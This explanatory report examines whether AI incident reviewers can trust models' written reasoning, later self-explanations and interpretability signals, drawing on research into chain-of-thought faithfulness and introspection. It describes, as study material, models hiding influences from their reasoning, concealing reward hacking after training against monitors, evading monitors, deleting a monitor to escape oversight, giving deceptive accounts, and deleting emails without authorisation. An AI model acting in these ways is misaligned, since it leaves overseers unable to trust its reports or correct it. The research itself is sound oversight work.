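# How far model explanations and interpretability evidence can be trusted in reviewing AI incidents

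## What an incident review needs to know about a model

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. An incident is an event in which an agent causes harm or does something nobody authorised. A near-miss is an event in which an agent could have caused harm but the model, a person, a safeguard or luck prevented it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the OECD's slightly different definitions, in which an incident is an event that led to harm and a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Reviewers have reason to study both incidents and near-misses, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) counts near-misses as a valuable source of learning.

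A review of an AI incident covers much of the same ground as an air-accident inquiry, from equipment to management. Reviewers also have material that older inquiries lacked, because the model writes out reasoning before it acts, answers questions about its conduct afterwards, and can often be run again from the same starting point. How far reviewers can trust this material depends on what they want to learn from it.

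### A near-miss and four questions

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to delete an old copy of its customer database. The agent lists the databases on the server, picks the live one instead and writes the delete command. It stops before running the command and tells the engineer who set the task, "I noticed that this database is still in use, so I have not deleted it."

A reviewer opens the transcript, the stored record of the run's instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. She has four questions to answer, and answering one does not answer the others.

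The reviewer needs to establish what happened. The agent's message is a claim that the reviewer can check against the server's log. The agent may never have sent the delete command, or it may have already removed something else. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, puts this kind of reconstruction first in any post-incident examination. It adds that some of the evidence may lie outside the company's systems, for instance in a web page that the agent read and that has since changed.

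An incident review needs to know whether the model detected, or registered, the fact that matters, which here is that the database was live. Suppose an early tool output listed 41 open connections. The number's presence in the transcript does not show that the model registered it or interpreted it as an engineer would.

An incident review needs to know whether the agent stopped because it detected the connections. It may have detected them but stopped for another reason. Perhaps the delete tool returned a confirmation request, and the agent would have stopped at any such request, whether or not the database was live.

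The review needs to know how often the agent would stop if the same situation were repeated. If it stops in 98 runs out of 100, the company has a safeguard of sorts, but if it stops in only five, the company was lucky that it stopped this time.

### Detection and decision

The right repair depends on whether a model only detected something or also acted on what it detected. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* imagines a model that deletes the code monitoring its own actions. The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The deletion is identical in both cases, but the repair is different. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape oversight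 will find a way round it.

Ezell and colleagues divide agent failures more finely, into failures of observation (the agent overlooks an input), understanding (it misses the input's significance), decision-making and carrying out the action. They say these categories are meant to generate hypotheses about behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the email's hidden commands from its user's requests, or had identified them and complied anyway.

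A model can also notice something that makes no difference to its behavior. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding pitch. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client was using the product to surveil an ethnic minority. In some runs the model wrote that it might be in a test, but it exposed the client, refused the task or complied at nearly the same rates in those runs as in the rest. The comparison is weak evidence, since the model wrote this in fewer than 10% of runs and may have suspected a test in others without saying so. Still, a reviewer who found the remark in a single transcript could easily have taken it as the explanation for what the model did.

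In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) find the same gap in the safety reports that developers publish with new models. A developer may report that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it believed the bypass was illegitimate, and identifying the model's belief correctly does not establish that.

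### Four sources of evidence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long series of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The computation ends with a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's context is everything it can process at a given moment: the instructions, the tool outputs and whatever it has written so far. The computation uses only this context and the model's weights, which are the fixed numbers it acquired in training.

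A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. In the near-miss, the reviewer might find a line such as "41 connections, this could be production" just above the decision to stop. If she takes that line as the reason for stopping, she assumes that it influenced the decision and that the model did not leave out other influences.

A follow-up answer is what a model says about its conduct when someone asks, during the run or after it. The model answers by processing the transcript again, and it may infer no more than any careful reader could from the same text. A reviewer who treats the answer as further evidence is assuming that it draws on the computation that produced the action.

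An activation trace is a model's activations over a transcript, together with an interpretability tool's reading of them. A reviewer who relies on a trace assumes that the tool has identified the right concept in the activations. If she uses the reading to explain an action, she also assumes that the model used that concept when it acted. Outside investigators can seldom use activation traces. Trout and colleagues think traces are unlikely to be practical for insurance claims soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are and developers would have to give outsiders access to their models. Developers already have that access, and Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic frequently uses such tools in its own evaluations.

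Resampling means rerunning the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript, often after an edit. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought can't support claims about cause, because it is only one draw from a distribution of possible ones. Suppose the reviewer reruns the model 100 times from just before its decision, and it stops in 90 runs. She then removes the line about the connections and reruns it another 100 times. If it now stops in 20, the connections caused most of the stops. If it stops in 88, either the agent gave the wrong reason or its other reasons were enough without that one. The method assumes that the reruns match the original conditions and that the edit changed only what the reviewer meant to change. Aditya and Gerson found edits of this kind their most effective way to test a hypothesis, and they name the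 second assumption as the main caveat.

### Why a transcript can usually be rerun

Unlike with a person, reviewers can often return a language model to the point just before a decision, with the same context, and rerun it a hundred times to see what it does. The model's weights stay fixed between runs, and it carries nothing from one run to the next except what the software puts into its context. The same model with the same context therefore produces the same probabilities for the next token, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

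The model involved in an incident may no longer be available, because developers withdraw and replace their models, and a rerun on a successor is evidence about the successor. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to record the model's exact version, temperature and seed. The temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and the seed is the number that starts the random sequence used to pick them.

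Randomness also limits what a rerun can show, even when the model is still available. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring on each run, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100 reruns. A reviewer who can't reproduce a rare failure this way has learned little except that it is rare.

The records a reviewer needs may also be missing or incomplete. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they would normally store nothing. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may run out before anyone recognises an attack planted in small steps. Even a complete message history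 can be insufficient. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also calls for a snapshot of the file system, and notes that a live outside service may respond differently the next time. It suggests that a language model could simulate the service's replies, but the reviewer would then have to trust the simulation too.

Context compaction is harder to spot. When a long task outgrows the maximum context length, the software in most popular agents asks the model to summarise the history, then replaces the history with the summary, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that the summary is then the agent's only record of that part of the run, that the agent treats its contents as established whether or not they happened, and that the next summary builds on it. *KVMem* (2026) formalises the loss of information. If two different histories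 produce the same summary, the model cannot tell from the summary alone which one took place.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lost in Context Compaction* how this can produce an incident. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted user message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the behaviour, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even with the instruction in its context.

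If the 41 connections in the database example appeared early in the run and compaction left them out of the summary, the agent could not have been acting on that output when it stopped, unless something else in the summary carried the information over. This holds even though the output is in the full log. A faithful rerun has to start from the summary, because a model that receives the full history is in a situation the agent was never in. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors of this kind are undetectable from the compacted context alone, so if the company kept only the summary, the reviewer may never learn that anything is missing.

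### Good and bad accounts

The agent's explanation of its stop can succeed in one respect and fail in another.

| An account is | if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | it names the factors that in fact produced the behaviour | The agent says it stopped because of the open connections, and without that line in its context it usually goes on to delete |
| Accurate | its statements about the world are true | The agent says the database had 41 open connections, and the server log agrees |
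| Complete | it leaves out no factor that mattered | The agent names the connections and the word "prod" in the server's name, and only those two influenced it |
| Confabulated | it is plausible, but the model had no access to the real cause and no intent to deceive | A time limit ended the run; the next day the model tells the reviewer that it stopped to protect customers |
| Deceptive | the model gives it in order to mislead | The agent stopped because it found that an engineer was watching the session; it tells the reviewer that it stopped to protect customers |

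An account can be accurate but unfaithful. The connections the agent cited were real, but it might have stopped at a confirmation notice even without them. There is no sharp line between an incomplete account and an unfaithful one, and Macar and colleagues use "unfaithful" for reasoning that omits information which affected the answer. The confabulated and deceptive accounts in the table have identical wording, so to call the account deceptive, a reviewer needs separate evidence that the model had registered the true reason and gave the other one to mislead her.

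### How much a signal should count

Suppose an interpretability tool flags the concept "live system" in the activations just before the agent stopped. In earlier trials of the same model, experimenters had controlled whether it knew that a system was live. The flag appeared in 30% of the runs where the model knew and in 20% of the runs where it did not. (These numbers too are invented.) The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, 1.5, and it multiplies the odds with which the reviewer began:

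odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

If she began at 50% (odds of 1 to 1), she ends at 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1). Counting runs gives the same result. The flag appears in 30 of 100 runs with knowledge and 20 of 100 runs without it, so 30 of the 50 flagged runs, or 60%, are runs with knowledge.

Suppose the reviewer does not have the 20% figure and knows only that the flag appears in 30% of the runs where the model knew. If it appears in 1% of the other runs, her estimate that the model knew should rise from 50% to 97%. If it appears in 30% of them, the flag is worthless and her estimate should stay at 50%. If it appears in 45%, her estimate should drop to 40%, because the flag is then a sign that the model did not know. She cannot work out this rate from the incident itself. It has to come from runs in which somebody already knows whether the model knew.

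Her starting estimate also matters. If she starts at 10%, the same flag with the same ratio of 1.5 raises her estimate only to 14%. On the more serious question of whether a model meant harm, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends starting low and lists ten cases of alarming behaviour for which researchers found a benign explanation.

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Aditya and Gerson usually had no known truth to check against, so they looked for agreement between methods that were unlikely to fail in the same way. Two independent signals with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would move the reviewer from 50% to 69%. But a model that answers follow-up questions often has its own chain of thought in its context. If its answer only repeats that chain of thought, the two count as one signal, which moves her only to 60%.

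## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

In the database example, the reviewer can't determine from the transcript alone whether the 41 connections the agent mentioned were the real reason it stopped. Researchers can measure how often written reasoning gives the real cause only when they already know that cause, and the simplest way to know it is to introduce it themselves.

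### The hint experiment

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question many times and records how often it picks each answer. She then adds a cue that points to one answer without giving a reason for it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and asks again. If the model now picks B far more often, the cue caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt differs. She then reads the chains of thought from the runs in which the model followed the cue and calculates the share that mention it, which researchers usually report as the faithfulness rate.

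Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They built sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature, as the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains. The feature changed the models' answers but did not appear in any of the chains of thought. Runs with similar reasoning therefore reached different answers, which should not happen if the question affected the answer only through the reasoning.

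In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or put errors into them, and models could still reach the correct answer, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). Lanham's test finds reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on, rather than the omitted causes that Turpin's test finds.

The models of 2023 wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Chen and colleagues ran the hint experiment on such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more favourable result, in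 which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. That experiment used only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases across 12 open-weight models. In 11.8% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its reasoning nor its final answer. The paper is mainly about the difference between what models acknowledge in their reasoning and in their answers. A model may mention a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer, so a reviewer who has only an agent's closing message can miss an influence that the chain of thought records.

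The gap between under 20% and roughly 88% is too wide for better models alone to explain. The models and hints differ, and the rule for what counts as an acknowledgement may differ too. Changing that rule can change the result substantially, even on identical transcripts.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

Few users tell a model which answer a professor prefers, so the hint experiment might exaggerate how often the problem arises in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) therefore used prompts without hints. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time.

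One such pair proves little, because a model that is unsure and answers yes half the time will, by chance, give the same answer to both questions in half of all pairs. If it answers yes to both in 90 pairs out of 100, something other than the sizes of X and Y is driving the answer, and neither argument mentions it. The paper also describes models that made an error in their reasoning and then corrected it without saying so, and models that used plainly illogical shortcuts on problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition. Arcuschin and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

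### An unmentioned hint and a false reason

In an invented example, a model has to choose between drugs A and B for a patient. Without a hint, it picks B in 20 runs out of 100. When a researcher adds that a professor favours B, it picks B in 70 out of 100. The chain of thought mentions the professor in seven of those 70 runs, so the researcher reports a faithfulness rate of 10%.

About 20 of the 70 runs would probably have ended in B anyway, so up to 20 of the other 63 chains had no influence to report. The professor did make the difference in the remaining 43 or more, but even those chains may contain no false statements. Suppose the reasoning in all of them is that the patient's kidneys are weak, that A is dangerous for weak kidneys, and that B is therefore the better choice. The patient's chart and the drug's label confirm this. Every sentence is true and the conclusion follows, but the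 chains omit that, without the professor, the model would more often have focused on the advantages of A.

The researcher tests whether the kidney argument had any effect by deleting the mention of the professor, leaving the argument in place and letting the model finish. If the model picks B in 95 runs out of 100, the argument is enough to produce the answer, and the mention of the professor made the model more likely to write that argument. The written reasoning is then incomplete because it omits the professor's influence. If the model picks B in only 20 runs, the argument had little effect, and the mention of the professor influenced the answer in some other way. The reasoning is false only if the chart shows healthy kidneys or the label doesn't contain the warning the argument cites.

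Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. On multi-step questions, other faithfulness tests passed many of the chains that the hint test had failed, including more than half of them in some models. Giving a model more room to reason also greatly increased how often it mentioned the hint, which suggests that some chains left it out only to be brief. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that the other omissions occur because sentences in a chain of thought mostly serve to get the task done, and mentioning the hint may not help with that. It also argues that the hint often nudges the reasoning as it proceeds, so the chain is not purely a justification for an answer the model had already chosen.

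This defence matters less to an incident reviewer than to a scientist. If a professor's stray remark is making a hospital's model change prescriptions, the hospital needs to know about the remark, and it can't learn that from reasoning that discusses only kidneys, even if the reasoning is sound.

### When the model has to write to think

The hints in these experiments are so easy to use that a model can take in "the professor thinks it is B" without writing about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asked in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) what happens when a hint takes work to understand. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model needs for long calculations and plans, and expects it to be most informative when the model can't do without it.

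METR began with hard maths problems whose answers were whole numbers, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. It kept only the problems that a model got wrong in all ten tries, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. The researchers wrote 131 clues. In one of the harder ones, the model had to find a brainteaser in an email exchange, solve it and add four. To measure a clue's difficulty, they asked the model for the clue's solution without any written reasoning. If the model gave the right number no more than 1% of the time, they classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

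In 21,272 runs with clues of that kind, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors. But the standard was lenient, because a chain of thought passed if it either acknowledged the clue or contained every major step from the clue to the answer. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, later wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. This passes because it contains the whole calculation. An investigator who read it would learn what the model had calculated but be misled about where the numbers came from. Under a stricter standard that required the model to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

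METR also gave OpenAI's o3 each problem and the solver's reasoning, without the clue, and had it judge whether the solver had used one. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 26, which would raise a reviewer's estimate of the probability that a clue was used from 50% to 96%, or from 1% to 21%. Detection was about as good on the easiest clues, which the reasoning often didn't mention. A reader can evidently tell that something is missing from the reasoning even when the clue isn't mentioned.

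Reasoning from a real incident would probably be harder to interpret than reasoning from METR's experiments. In the runs with a clue, the problem was too hard for the model to solve alone, so a correct answer without supporting work stood out. An agent's decision to delete a database leaves no such mismatch. METR also had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR says this prompt may have made models mention the clues more often than usual.

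Other methods also link the role of written reasoning to task difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations partway through their reasoning. On easy exam questions that mainly test recall, the probes could predict the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could, so the model had in effect settled on its answer and kept writing. On hard science questions that took several steps, the model looked much more like it was working out the answer as it wrote. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether what follows changes, and also finds that the text's causal role depends on the task's difficulty.

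Boppana and colleagues also found that sudden turns in the text, where a model backtracks or announces a realisation, occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the predicted answer. A line such as "wait, this might be the live one" is therefore more likely to reflect a real change than a habit of style, at least in those two models.

Models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures this range by how long the tasks take people, and reports that this length has doubled roughly every year. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on artificial problems and found that many of them can do computation that leaves no readable trace in the text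 and improves accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. The paper does not claim that this would hide misbehaviour from a monitor in a realistic setting. METR's result dates from August 2025, and a clue that forced Claude Opus 4 to write out its reasoning might not force a 2026 model to.

### Measurements on 2026 models

The hint experiment plants an outside influence, while *Value Leakage* (Betley et al., 2026) looks for influences that come from the model's own values. In one task, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and says he will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain threshold. In a matching version, he will donate if it is below. If the promised donation had no effect, estimates would fall on the side that helps the good cause half the time, and the model would score 0 for bias. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini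 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8. GPT-5.6 had the lowest score among frontier models, 0.16.

Claude's reasoning on this task shows why counting mentions isn't enough. Claude often mentioned the threshold, so its reasoning would have passed a test that only looked for a mention. But it also repeatedly wrote that the threshold had no influence, while successive revisions moved its estimate to the side that would trigger the donation. Qwen models, by contrast, often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause. *Value Leakage* calls an influence covert if the text would mislead someone who took it at face value. That definition leaves open whether Claude was hiding the bias or had no access to it.

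The comparison between companies is shaky, since the researchers developed most of their tasks by trying them on Claude, and a low score may mean only that a model has weaker preferences about charity. The evidence that the bias exists is stronger. The researchers could see it only by comparing two sets of runs, because in a single transcript a somewhat high giraffe estimate looks like any other rough guess. Anthropic cites the paper in its September 2026 assessment of four security incidents, as evidence that models don't put everything they are thinking into their chain of thought. Anthropic also says there that its first report on those incidents relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

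On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card, the technical report published with the model, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). The card calls the drop a "substantial decrease" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

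OpenAI cautions that its evidence that Astra could escape its monitors came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try to escape them. It saw no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It also judges Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But if the monitors that raised those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

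Lower monitorability makes a clean transcript weaker evidence of innocence. Suppose a model that knowingly exceeds its authority writes something incriminating in 80% of such runs, and an innocent model never does. (These figures are invented too.) If a reviewer initially puts the probability that the model knew at 50%, a chain of thought with nothing incriminating in it should lower her estimate to about 17%. If the model writes something incriminating in only 40% of such runs, the same chain of thought should lower her estimate only to about 38%.

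### How training changes what the text shows

A developer can unintentionally make a model's reasoning less informative. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt. If the grader sees the chain of thought as well as the result, training rewards reasoning that looks good to the grader, and a model may stop writing down a bad reason while still acting on it. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training against a chain-of-thought monitor led models to conceal reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task.

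Anthropic has accidentally exposed reasoning to the training signal. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this affected around 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second such accident at the company. Redwood Research says this significantly reduces its confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal any intent to misbehave. Anyone reviewing an incident with that model should therefore ask Anthropic what the model's reasoning was exposed to during training, since only the developer can answer. The accident doesn't show that any particular chain of thought is misleading.

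Companies also have a financial reason to make models write less, because they pay for every token. Network design can reduce the amount of text too. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation for each token written. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about the legibility of Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

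A faithfulness rate applies only to the model version it was measured on. *Value Leakage* found Qwen3.6 much less biased than Qwen3.5 on the giraffe task and similar tasks. A reviewer who uses a rate published for the previous version may greatly overestimate or underestimate the current version's faithfulness.

### From single answers to long runs

Nearly all of these experiments concern single answers to a question, whereas an agent may work for hours and take hundreds of actions. METR argues that this length helps the reviewer. For example, an agent trying to find out which of several databases is the old copy has to list them, compare their sizes and dates, and carry results from one step to the next. Much of that work should appear in the chain of thought, where the reviewer can check it against the tool outputs.

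A model may not need written reasoning to decide to go ahead with a deletion. Whether the deletion falls within the task is a yes-or-no judgement that the model can make while producing the next word, much as it can take in a professor's opinion without writing about it. The written reasoning from a long run can therefore contain thousands of faithful words and still omit the judgement that the outcome depended on.

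Betley and colleagues saw something similar in coding agents. They asked the agents to grade a file of answers that were all written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. All the agents gave higher marks to answers attributed to a more capable model, and their messages to the user mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the marks. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not in OpenAI's Codex.

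*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating written reasoning as an explanation at all, and finds the practice common in high-stakes fields. In its sample, 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems presented the chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. The warning is sound when the question is why a model acted, but too strong when the question is what the model had registered, because a model that uses a fact in its written reasoning has registered it, whether or not the fact affected the decision.

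If the database agent had deleted the live copy after writing only "old copy, safe to remove", that line wouldn't show that it had overlooked the open connections, since models often leave out considerations they can take in without effort. But if the agent had written twenty steps earlier that one of the 41 connections was its own and the other 40 belonged to customers, the reviewer would know it had noticed them. She would still have to find out whether that information was in its context when it ran the command, and why it went ahead.

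## Experiments on whether models can explain themselves when asked later

If the agent deletes the live database and its written reasoning doesn't explain why, the reviewer can ask it. It will almost certainly give a fluent answer, but that answer may not be accurate. Psychologists studied the same problem in people decades before language models existed.

### Reasons people give for their choices

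*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they did not recognise them as a cause of their answers, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

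Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking back at how they made it. If so, an outsider should do just as well. To test this, researchers had women read a job applicant's file and rate her, and varied five facts in the file, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each fact had influenced their ratings, and other participants, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how much it had. For the applicant's intelligence, both groups were accurate, and their answers had correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match. For how much the women liked her, their correlation was −0.31, and for two further ratings it was 0.14 or less. The outsiders were neither more nor less accurate on these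 ratings.

An accurate explanation is therefore not enough to show that someone has looked inward. Nisbett and Wilson propose counting a report as awareness only if it is more accurate than one from an observer who has a general description of the situation. They admit they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and other psychologists have disputed how far their findings extend, but their test is useful whichever side is right.

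Applied to language models, it tests for privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines privileged access as a model's ability, when suitably questioned, to reach internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. In an incident review, the outsider could be a different model that reads the same transcript. If that model explains the deletion as well as the agent does, the agent's answer adds no information beyond the transcript.

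### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained to predict it. They fine-tuned Llama 70B (trained it further on examples) to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same number of facts about Llama. On kinds of prompt that neither had seen in this training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra training examples did not close the gap.

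Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model simulates its reply internally and then reads off the property in question. That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, and an agent's run is far longer than a film review. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make them change an answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. A reviewer should give this result more weight than the one about second characters, because she also wants to know what influenced a decision.

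Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself well only because no other model resembles it as closely. They tested 21 open models without any extra training, including near-twins that differed only in the random starting point of their training. They measured which of two sentences a model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If a model could look inward, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than its twin's, but they did not. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. Song and colleagues allow that larger, closed models might do better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a similar failure from 2026, in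 which models were no better at predicting their own temperature setting than at predicting other models'.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to an incident review because they concern explanations, but their results conflict on whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how a change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. Each model got much better at this, but the other model, trained on the same data, predicted that behaviour equally well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much an explanation of one model's behaviour helps a separate model predict what the first will do. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger models.

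The two experiments may disagree because their outsiders had different information. Those in Karvonen's experiment had learned from many examples of the target's behaviour, while those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had only inputs and outputs. Some of the advantage in the second experiment may also come from the reasoning the model wrote before answering, which a reviewer can often read. But the Gemma 3 models also showed an advantage, and they aren't reasoning models, so this can't explain all of it.

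### What a model knows about its habits

A model may be better at describing how it generally behaves than at explaining why it did one particular thing. Song and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, *Tell Me About Yourself*, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code could describe this behavior, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Song and colleagues suspect that the models' original training data already linked such code with such descriptions, which would mean the models could produce them without introspection.

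In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make a model broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions did, even though the researchers showed them no examples of their behaviour when asking for the ratings. A developer could use such ratings as a quick warning that an update has changed how a model tends to behave, but they would not help a reviewer explain why an agent deleted a particular database.

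### Concept injection

To test whether a model can report its internal states accurately, an experimenter needs to know what some of those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by adding a known concept to a model's activations. He prompted a Claude model with "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words. This left a pattern of numbers that represents dust. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. He added the dust pattern to the model's activations while it processed the question and its reply.

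A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before it had used the word. Without the last condition, the model could have inferred the injection as a reader would, by noticing that it kept writing about dust.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings, which included injecting the pattern about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed". Its successful answers also included details that Lindsey couldn't verify, such as descriptions of how the thought felt, and he warns that the model may have made them up.

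*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on two open models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, and found moderate detection rates and no false alarms with the standard question. It also found that in Gemma, some features respond to the disturbance shortly after the injection and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends on a largely separate mechanism in later layers.

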